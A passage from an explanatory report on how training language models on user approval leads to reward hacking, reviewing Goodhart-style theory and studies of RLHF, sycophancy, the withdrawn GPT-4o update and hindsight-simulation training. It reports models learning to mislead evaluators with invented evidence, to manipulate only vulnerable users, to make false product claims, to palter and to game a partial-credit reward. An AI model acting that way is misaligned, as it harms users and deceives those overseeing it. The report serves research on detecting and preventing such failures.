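The chance of extreme errors also affects how much optimization a proxy can withstand. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. They distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

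If the errors are heavy-tailed, an assistant can get a very high average score while staying close to the original model and without improving the true value of its answers. It only has to produce an occasional answer whose score is far above its true value, and such answers are not rare enough in the original model for the KL penalty to discourage them. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of *V*, and *V* has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

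Independence is essential to this reassuring result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard bell curve. The proxy is exact for unusually good or bad answers but noisy for middling ones, with *V* between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of true value, so the proxy looks unbiased. Yet an answer with an extremely high score is almost certainly a middling one with a lucky error. However high the score, the true value of such answers can't average much more than 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1. Either way, true value stops growing.)

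Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Light-tailed independent errors would not produce the declines that Gao and colleagues saw, so Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value depend on each other. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

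Users' own ratings on a five-point scale are bounded, so they have no heavy tail. This offers little protection, because false assurances in the example caused harm with scores no higher than 5.

### When agreement is enough

Average agreement can justify optimization under some conditions. The simplest is that approval and benefit are jointly normal, meaning that together they form a two-dimensional bell curve. Reweighting by e^(λ*A*) then moves the curve without changing its shape, so the covariance stays the same at every λ. With the standard deviations and correlation from the example, benefit would rise by 0.47 for each unit of λ indefinitely. Even a correlation of 0.1 would guarantee improvement, though more slowly. So a weak correlation caused by noisy measurement can be a better sign than a strong one that hides a few harmful answers that users rate highly. But an ordinary sample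 contains few extreme answers, so it can't show whether the bell curve still holds at the extremes that strong optimization would reach.

A more general condition is that average benefit never falls as approval rises, so answers rated 5 are on average at least as good for people as those rated 4, and so on down the scale. If this holds, the covariance can't become negative in any reweighted mix. The first assistant fails this condition at the top of the scale. The guarantee covers only reweighting, and real training may also produce new kinds of answer whose benefit nobody has measured.

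Weak optimization can be safe without either condition. How weak it has to be depends on the correlation *r* and on how far the mix has moved, which we can measure by χ², the sum of *q*²/*p* over all answers, minus 1. Approval can rise without benefit only through the part of it that is unrelated to benefit, and the average of that part can't move by more than √χ² of its standard deviations. With both gains in standard deviations of the original mix, this gives

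gain in benefit ≥ (gain in approval − √(1 − *r*²) × √χ²) / *r*

At λ = 1 in the example, the formula guarantees that benefit rises by at least 0.24 on the original scale, and the actual rise is 0.31. At λ = 4, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.56, and the actual loss is 0.53. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore evidence in favour of a modest amount of training.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) similarly defines a reasonable proxy as one that is positively correlated with the true reward under the original system's behaviour. In its traffic example, average speed is such a proxy for short commuting times when people drive normally, but a system optimized for average speed did worse on commuting times than typical human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the optimized system fell below the one it started from. By that standard, the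 first assistant at λ = 2 is not yet hacking, since its benefit of 0.73 is still above the 0.49 it started from. Khalaf and colleagues would count it as hacking because benefit has passed its peak. A developer needs the comparison with the starting point to decide whether to release the model, and the comparison with the peak to decide when to stop training.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalize χ² instead of KL divergence during training because χ² rises much more when rare answers become common. If false assurances grow from 1% to 52% of answers, χ² reaches about 27, while KL divergence is only about 2. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the whole set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, in case the chosen proxy is a bad one.

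Some evidence suggests that average reward scores predict reasonably well whether moderate optimization will make agreement more or less common. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the averages predicted. But Shapira and colleagues show that under stronger optimization, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make agreement more common even when correct replies score higher on average.

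Developers can also deliberately limit optimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers unlike those the reward model usually sees. With the penalty, performance kept improving as *n* grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions in models that control robots. The rate of safe completion was 43.8% without selection. Good settings raised it by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain.

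These methods mainly guard against mistakes by the reward model. If users really like false assurances, a high predicted rating for one is accurate, and the reward model's training data may include many of them. A penalty for unfamiliar answers would then not apply to them.

### What to measure instead

A developer who wants to know whether ratings are a safe target should measure benefit among the highest-rated answers. A random sample of 100 answers from the first assistant has a 37% chance of containing no false assurances. In that case, the developer would see only useful and poor answers, and a perfect correlation of 1.00 between approval and benefit. If the developer instead checked 20 answers rated 5, all 20 would be harmful.

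Developers also need to measure benefit at several strengths of optimization. Khalaf and colleagues describe a low-effort first step, collecting the proxy score and the true reward for a sample of answers and calculating the best strength from them. This works only if the sample contains enough of the answers that stronger optimization would favour. For the first assistant at λ = 4, a random sample of 1,000 answers provides about as much information as 36 answers from the optimized version would. Beyond modest strengths, developers need to generate answers from the more strongly optimized version and test those.

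Best-of-*n* makes this fairly easy, because developers can raise *n* from 4 to 16 to 64 without training anything. But the results don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model in KL divergence for the same amount of optimization, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for the other.

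Benefit can also change direction more than once as optimization gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state that true reward has at most one turning point under best-of-n and similar methods, which is correct if average benefit changes direction at most once as approval rises. But if the first assistant also had a fourth, extremely rare kind of answer that users rated even higher and that helped them, benefit would rise, fall and rise again. Adding an equally rare but harmful kind with still higher ratings would make benefit fall once more, so good results at two or three optimization strengths don't guarantee good results at the next.

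Testing versions stronger than the one intended for release can make a drop in benefit easier to detect. If each person in a trial gets one answer from the first assistant, researchers would need about 1,300 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the small drop between λ = 1 and λ = 2. They would need only about 14 per version to have the same chance of detecting the much larger drop between λ = 1 and λ = 4. Tests of the strongest versions should start with written scenarios, to avoid harming people with real problems.

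## When training on immediate approval has misled models

The three-answer assistant is hypothetical. To find out whether training on immediate approval causes this kind of trouble in practice, we need cases where someone trained a model on people's ratings, or on a stand-in for them, and then checked what it learned. There are only a few such cases, and critics have since cast doubt on one of the best known.

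The cases suggest four conditions under which foresight feedback is likely to misdirect training:

- The rater can't check the answer.
- The assistant can influence what the rater expects.
- The cost of a bad answer arrives after the rating.
- A pleasing falsehood is easier to produce than an answer that is both pleasing and true.

The shopper who wanted an 8K television met all four conditions. He couldn't see the specifications, his expectations came from the chatbot, and he rated the conversation before the set arrived. The store had no 8K sets, so no true answer could have pleased him as much as the false claim that a set was 8K, and making that claim took no effort. None of the conditions holds when a reader complains that a summary is too long.

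When raters can't check answers, training favors false ones only if they have some advantage over true ones, such as sounding more certain or being easier to write.

### Raters who could not check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied the accuracy of reward models.) In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

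The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
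| Evaluations that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more accurate. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

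These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim.

That failure to replicate covers only one setting. The evaluators did make those mistakes, so the study still shows that people can approve of a model more without its answers getting much better. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, and the figures in the table are not a reliable estimate of how much RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

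Even without the bugs, the programming experiment would have tested training on approval only indirectly. The model was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human approval because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments. Like the evaluators' checks, the reward left difficult cases untested.

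*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared users who could see the outcome with users who could not. A small language model did tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model, reading the user's reactions, judged to have satisfied the user. In a simulated online shop, the user knew whether the purchase was right. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer saw only the conversation, not the database that recorded whether a booking had changed.

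The customers often thanked the agent for work it had not done. As a result, about 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models tested dropped from a 23% completion rate on its test tasks to 4%.

Not all of that fall came from misleading thanks. Versions of the same model trained only on true successes also scored lower, falling from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The damage was clearer on airline tasks, where the runs trained on true successes ended at 35% and those trained on reactions averaged 2%. The smaller model learned from fewer conversations, and its airline score did not change.

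A developer could have seen the problem with the airline tasks before training, because customers clearly approved after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes. Some of these tasks required the agent to refuse a request, which may be why customers so rarely approved when it did them correctly. In the retail tasks, by contrast, customers approved after 50% of successes and 6% of failures.

Performance could still decline under training on reactions when users could see the outcome. In the shop, four of five runs trained on reactions did nearly as well after two weeks as those trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 points out of 100, compared with about 62 for runs trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp could not explain the decline, since at least 90% of the four runs' training examples were real successes. All the users were simulated and the models were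 tiny by current standards, so these results are a reason to check what users can see, not an estimate of the risk for a commercial assistant.

### Assistants that learn whom to manipulate

An assistant can also earn approval by changing the rater's mind, as the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings did. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models using simulated users' ratings as the reward. In settings modelled on ordinary uses of an assistant, the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

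Some invented numbers show why a vulnerable group this small can affect training. Suppose a manipulative reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by 5 points and lowers everyone else's by 1 point. The effect on the average rating depends on who receives it:

- everyone: (2% × 5) − (98% × 1) = −0.88
- only vulnerable users: 2% × 5 = +0.10

Training would discourage a model from manipulating every user but reward one that can tell users apart and manipulate only some of them. The developer would have trouble noticing because the average rating would rise by only a tenth of a point.

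The experiment shows that a model can learn this strategy when some users reward it. Because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how many real people would reward manipulation, or how strongly. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment so far. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the study by Wen and colleagues, so that critique came from someone who sees some basis for the general worry.

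### Agreement as a cheap way to please

The user's opinion is often in the prompt, so an assistant can please them by repeating it. When the user is wrong, explaining why takes more work, and they may not enjoy the explanation. Whether training makes agreement more common depends on how raters compare replies that agree with the user to replies that correct them.

Shapira and colleagues show that scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on how decisively each kind of reply wins, as well as how often. Suppose an assistant can respond to a user's mistake with one agreeing reply or any of ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 60% of the time. The tenth correction is so clear that raters prefer it to the agreeing reply 99% of the time.

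The agreeing reply wins about 54% of all these comparisons. But the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so its average advantage is:

0.9 × log(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10

The reward model therefore scores corrections slightly higher on average, and weak optimization makes agreement less common. A developer who looked only at the 54% would have predicted that agreement would become more common.

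The size of the change also depends on how often the original model agrees with mistakes. If that share is *p* and the optimization pressure λ is small, the share changes by about

λ × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

With λ = 0.5 and a reward difference of 0.5 in favour of agreeing, the rate of agreement rises by about 5 percentage points in a model that starts at 30%, but by only about a quarter of a point in one that starts at 1%. A model that rarely gives in to a user's mistakes is therefore somewhat protected under weak optimization, though strong optimization can make even very rare answers common.

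Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on human preferences and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often afterward. This is consistent with their theory, but comparing the two models doesn't show which part of the training caused the increase.

They also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the answer that shares it, whereas a stranger may recognize the mistake. If this is right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are riskier to train on than the judgments of hired raters. Researchers could test this by asking both users and strangers to rate the same pairs of answers.

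One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, and prove that it otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. The penalty would not make the model less sycophantic than it was before this training. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses a claim only by omission. Shapira and colleagues have not tested how well the penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

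### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update included several changes, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes involving the assistant's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. Each had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

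The standard evaluations looked good before launch, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers, and it chose to launch. Afterwards it said that it would:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch
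- give more weight to testers' impressions
- add evaluations for sycophancy
- let some users try new versions early and comment on them

This case shows that a model can get good ratings in a small trial even though its developer soon judges it unfit for release. OpenAI changed several things together, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. To find out, the company would have to train the same model with and without that signal and compare the results. OpenAI also didn't measure whether users made worse decisions or felt worse later, so we can't tell how much the update harmed them either.

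### Approval of conversations that distort beliefs

Sharma and colleagues looked for three risks in conversations with Claude. An assistant might distort what users believe, for instance by agreeing that their colleagues are spying on them. It might replace a user's values with its own, such as by calling a partner "toxic" and telling the user to leave. Or it might take over a user's actions, such as by writing intimate messages that the user sends word for word.

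Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

Flagged conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk, received an above-average share of thumbs-up for all three kinds of risk. The share was much lower when users had acted or made judgments against their own values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

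The high ratings from users with false beliefs are the most worrying result for training. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of their beliefs, and most still held them. As far as they knew, the assistant had helped them discover the truth, so they had no reason to rate it badly.

The low ratings from users with regrets are less informative, because the classifier looked for signs such as a user saying they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who say this are unhappy, so we would expect them to give a thumbs-down.

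The classifications are also imprecise. A language model sorted conversations into four levels of risk, from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But a rating one level too high can move a conversation from mild to moderate, which gets it flagged.

The lack of ratings for alternative replies is a more serious limitation, because people who want to hear that they are right may rate any friendly assistant highly. The pattern held across subject areas, so subject alone does not explain it, but differences between the people within each area still could.

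### A reward model that did not follow the thumbs

Sharma and colleagues then wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into the risky behaviour, such as by asking it to settle a moral question for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The researchers selected the best of up to 32 answers using a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of risky answers did not clearly rise or fall as the researchers chose from more candidates.

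Someone who had seen only the thumbs ratings would probably have predicted a rise. The difference may be partly because this reward model reflects honesty and harmlessness as well as users' immediate satisfaction. But a flat average is less reassuring than it seems, for three reasons.

Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out in an overall average. The reward scores that Shapira and colleagues measured were higher for agreement on some questions and for correction on others. If selection made risky answers 10 percentage points more common on 40% of prompts and 7 points less common on the other 60%, the overall rate would hardly change, but users with prompts in the first group would still get worse answers.

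The model that graded the answers also sometimes gave different grades to answers with no apparent difference. Such random mistakes make a real trend look flatter. Some answers got a better grade than others with the same advice because they added a phrase such as "but you know best", which may do little to protect the user.

Choosing the best of 32 answers is fairly mild optimization. It shifts the distribution of answers by at most about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning can shift it much further. In this test, the reward model did not strongly encourage risky answers at that level of optimization, but it did little to discourage them, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers.

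### Information that only users have

Developers could respond to these problems by replacing human ratings with judgments from other models. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or supervision by models, which need not reproduce raters' preference for agreement. But users know things about their own problems that a model does not.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how much users' complaints help models revise faulty answers. The models revised the answers either with or without seeing what the user had said was wrong. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

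| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and had a strong model judge which revision was better. In real conversations, it chose the fixed version only 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. A developer who relied on this judge would often reject the answer that solved the user's problem.

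The figures for planted errors are more reliable because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong. They also used a model to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its judgments matched those of human checkers well on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) but poorly on real conversations (0.24).

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the complaints to revise individual answers and did not train a model on them. Complaints cover only the problems that users notice. A user can report that the code crashed or that the assistant misunderstood the question, but not that it missed a tax deduction they have never heard of. Still, written complaints contain far more information than a thumbs-down, so developers have good reason to keep collecting them and to use them mainly for problems users can see.

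### Gaps that predict trouble

A gap between approval and benefit misdirects training when it changes which answer gets the higher reward. Only some of the gaps that researchers measure do this.

| Finding before training | What it implies for training |
|---|---|
| Later ratings are lower by the same amount for every answer | No misdirection |
| Ratings are noisy, but the errors don't favour worse answers | Slower learning, in the right direction on average |
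| For the same prompt, users reward worse answers more | Misdirection, even under weak optimization |
| Ratings agree with benefit on average, but some of the highest-rated answers are harmful | Improvement at first, then possible harm under stronger optimization |
| Harmful conversations get higher ratings than other conversations | A warning, but no prediction without ratings of alternative answers |

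The thumbs ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues belong in the last row. Experiments that randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a neutral assistant are stronger evidence, because similar groups of people rate the two assistants. Their results suggest that a developer who chooses between those assistants by approval will often pick the sycophantic one. Whether training would make the neutral assistant sycophantic also depends on how often it already gives agreeable answers and how strongly the developer optimizes for approval.

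Some gaps don't appear in ratings, no matter when the developer collects them. The customers who could not see the database and the users who had adopted false beliefs were sincerely pleased. To find such a gap, the developer has to check the database or the facts.

Developers should also look for gaps within groups of users and types of prompt, because an average can hide both a vulnerable minority and effects that cancel out. This is expensive with a random sample, because if 2% of users are vulnerable, a study needs about 10,000 people to include 200 of them. Recruiting people likely to be vulnerable, such as those in a crisis, is cheaper, but researchers should then start with conversations that can't make things worse for them.

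## Experiments that train on hindsight feedback

Developers can avoid rewarding some pleasing falsehoods by collecting ratings after users learn how things turned out. But real outcomes take time, and it would be wrong to let people act on bad advice just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), trains an assistant on judgments that a simulated user makes after seeing the result of a decision.

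### How hindsight simulation works

In the shopping version, training has five steps:

1. A chatbot advises a simulated shopper who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has most of the product details, while the shopper sees the prices at most.
2. The shopper, played by a larger language model, buys one of three items or leaves without buying anything.
3. The shopper learns the result, for instance that the set is not 8K.
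4. The shopper, who has also visited a second store, says which store gave better service.
5. A training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to answer as the preferred store did.

A language model can simulate the result in step 3, but the system can look up a simple fact, such as resolution, in the product data. The shopper learns only about the item they bought under "partial hindsight" and about all the items under "oracle hindsight".

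Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots, one built on Llama 2 and the other on Llama 3, using 10,000 comparisons for each. They trained other copies on immediate feedback, which leaves out step 3.

### Why inflated expectations stop paying

Suppose neither store has an 8K set. The first store's chatbot claims that one of its sets is 8K, and the second store's chatbot admits that none of its sets are. If the shopper rates the stores right after the two conversations, he prefers the first, so training makes such claims more common. If he rates them after learning that the set he bought is not 8K, he prefers the second, and the same two conversations train the chatbot not to make the claim.

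This works only if the chatbot can't affect the result the shopper sees except by changing what he buys. Facts from the product data meet this condition, but a result made up by a language model that has read the conversation might not. The model could take the false claim about 8K as true and describe a beautiful 8K picture, and the claim would earn a high rating again. For career advice, where there is no product data, a developer could show the model simulating the result what the user decided but not what the assistant promised.

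The theory behind RLHS also assumes that people correctly judge everything that has happened to them so far. The user with the missed tax deduction doesn't, so her hindsight rating would still reward the mistake.

A rating can also come too early to reflect most of the benefit. Liang and colleagues show that if researchers compare two assistants after *N* periods, the measured difference in benefit is within this distance of the full difference:

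γ^(*N*+1) × (highest benefit per period − lowest) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before. If monthly benefit ranges from −1 to 1 and each month counts 10% less than the month before, the error after a year could be as large as 5.1, out of a possible 20. It takes 43 months to guarantee an error below 0.2. These are worst-case figures. A shopper can check a television's resolution on the first day, but someone changing careers might have to wait years before giving a rating.

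### Results with simulated users

Utility is the score from the shopping example in the first section. It ranges from −1 for an unsuitable item to 1 for the cheapest suitable item, with 0 for no purchase. If the shopper has no price preference, any suitable item scores 1.

The table shows the results for the Llama 2 chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains on a reward model's scores, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the recorded comparisons.

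| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction but lowered utility, until the average shopper would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback raised both. With immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because PPO keeps generating new answers and rewarding those that score well, while DPO learns from a fixed set.

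Training still worked with a weaker simulator. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model with the chatbot's own smaller one, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging for developers who can't simulate people accurately, but the test covered a simple decision.

An example from Liang and colleagues shows how partial hindsight can fail. A shopper who can't see prices wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight says that only the $950 one qualifies, and the shopper buys it. The shopper never learns about the cheaper one and, because the racks adjust, has no complaint. The utility score, the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, is 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the shopper seeing only the item they bought, so training can still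 reward the chatbot for hiding or misstating other prices.

They also simulated advice about restaurants and online courses, and report that hindsight training again did better than training on immediate feedback. These tests add less variety than their subjects suggest, because the problem is much the same in all three settings. Each option has eight attributes that are present, absent or unspecified, plus a price band. Only the subject matter changes, so a diner asks about fresh pasta and a shopper asks about 8K.

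Some evidence suggests that the effects extend beyond this kind of choice. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognize made-up content, the original Llama 3 model classified 57% of question-answering examples correctly. The figure fell to 50% after training on immediate feedback but was 58% after hindsight training. For summaries, the three figures were 58%, 51% and 60%. The main benefit of hindsight training here was avoiding the drop, as its gains over the original model were small.

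### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama 3 chatbot on people recruited online. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from their test set and assigned 20 people to each. For each scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained on partial hindsight.

Participants read what they were supposed to want and could ask the chatbot about the desired feature or the price. They decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the item had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and these choices determined the regret rate.

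| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 | −0.05 (−0.33 to 0.23) |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 | 1.06 (0.69 to 1.43) |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 | 0.59 (0.38 to 0.80) |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 | −0.41 |

The intervals follow from the published averages and standard deviations, treating all 200 people as independent.

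Users gave nearly the same immediate ratings to two chatbots whose utility differed by 0.59. The small difference in approval could be due to chance, so this is not a ranking gap. But a developer who used these ratings to choose between the chatbots would have done little better than by tossing a coin. Collecting more ratings might not have helped. If the true difference in approval is 0.05 in favor of the worse chatbot, a developer would need about 6,200 people per chatbot for an 80% chance of detecting it, and would then pick the worse one.

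### How much the human study supports

The purchases were hypothetical, so participants did not have to use the television they chose. They earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work. As in the fund experiment, people with more at stake might have checked the chatbot's claims.

Participants also couldn't question the chatbot freely, because Liang and colleagues had generated the replies in advance. Each chatbot's performance therefore depends on the scripts for only ten scenarios, however many people read them. The published p-value for utility (4 × 10⁻⁸) matches a test that ignores this dependence. If the true advantage of hindsight training varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for the average advantage widens to roughly 0.16 to 1.02. That still favours hindsight training, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain, even for shopping scenarios like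 these.

The hindsight rating, the utility score and the regret rate all depend heavily on whether the item has the required feature, so they aren't independent confirmations. That is also what the simulated shoppers found out during training. The study shows that the chatbot learned to help people get that feature in new scenarios, but not that people would be better off in ways that training never revealed, such as owning a television that lasts.

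A developer with the product data could also penalize false claims directly. The human study didn't test a chatbot trained this way, so it can't show whether simulating decisions and outcomes is worth the extra effort. It also didn't include the original, untrained chatbot or a group with no chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the 0.59 difference came from harm by immediate feedback and how much from improvement by hindsight feedback, or how much either chatbot helped compared with shopping alone.

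No person supplied the training labels for either chatbot. To check the simulated shopper, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The model's choice of the better store matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, a perfect match is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. Comparing the model only with the majority also hides how many people disagreed.

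Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility among users of the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not among users of the other chatbot (p = 0.47). These two results don't show that the correlations differ, which requires a direct test. If each p-value comes from 100 people, the correlations have magnitudes of about 0.34 and 0.07. A direct test gives a p-value of about 0.05 if the smaller correlation is positive and 0.003 if it is negative, before allowing for the shared scripts. The difference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the two separate p-values.

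The rate of false claims is better evidence that hindsight training made the chatbot more truthful. Across the ten scenarios, the rate was 80% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and zero for the one trained on hindsight feedback.

### Follow-up work

No independent team seems to have replicated the human study. The closest follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), comes from largely the same researchers and reuses their chatbots. It examined how training on immediate satisfaction had affected the chatbots' claims. For the cheapest item in each scenario, the researchers varied the information the Llama 3 chatbot had about the feature the shopper wanted.

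| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the item had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The feature was present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature was unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature was absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The chatbot had mostly learned to say yes, but its knowledge of the facts does not seem to have worsened to the same extent. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers and found that its claims matched those beliefs less closely than before.

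They also looked at paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering in a reply was associated with a utility 0.49 lower, after adjusting for three other kinds of misleading language. After training, the difference was 0.89. A system that checks only whether statements are true would miss paltering, but a disappointed buyer might still give a bad rating. Hindsight feedback might therefore catch problems that fact-checking misses, but the experiments don't test this because they compare chatbots only before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

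The four kinds of misleading language became 27 to 58 percentage points more common in the shopping scenarios, but only 8 to 10 points more common across 2,400 new scenarios with 100 different assistant roles. Training on shopping therefore seems to make chatbots somewhat more misleading in other settings, but much of the effect is specific to the training task.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains one model to advise another, using the results of the advised model's work as the training signal rather than whether the advice sounds good. The advised models followed most of the advice at least in part, but an AI agent's response to advice is poor evidence of how a person would respond.

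Running the task to find out whether advice worked can be expensive, so developers are tempted to use a substitute. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), one run of the advised agent took about four minutes and cost about a dollar, so the researchers instead rewarded an adviser for matching a teacher model's recommendations. Despite the method's name, this reward did not measure whether the agent performed better. It rose from 0.57 to 0.74 during training, but the adviser had learned to recommend the same approach for almost every question, because that earned generous partial credit.

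### When "hindsight" means the user's next message

Several recent methods train models on what a user says after a response. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) calls the user's next message hindsight information. In one example, a user who wants only "yes" or "no" asks whether water is wet, and complains when the assistant answers with a full sentence.

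The method shows the same model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. More precisely, it does this for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

training signal = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

If adding the complaint to the model's context lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 50% to 10%, the signal is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely. An unrelated next message, such as a question about arithmetic, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

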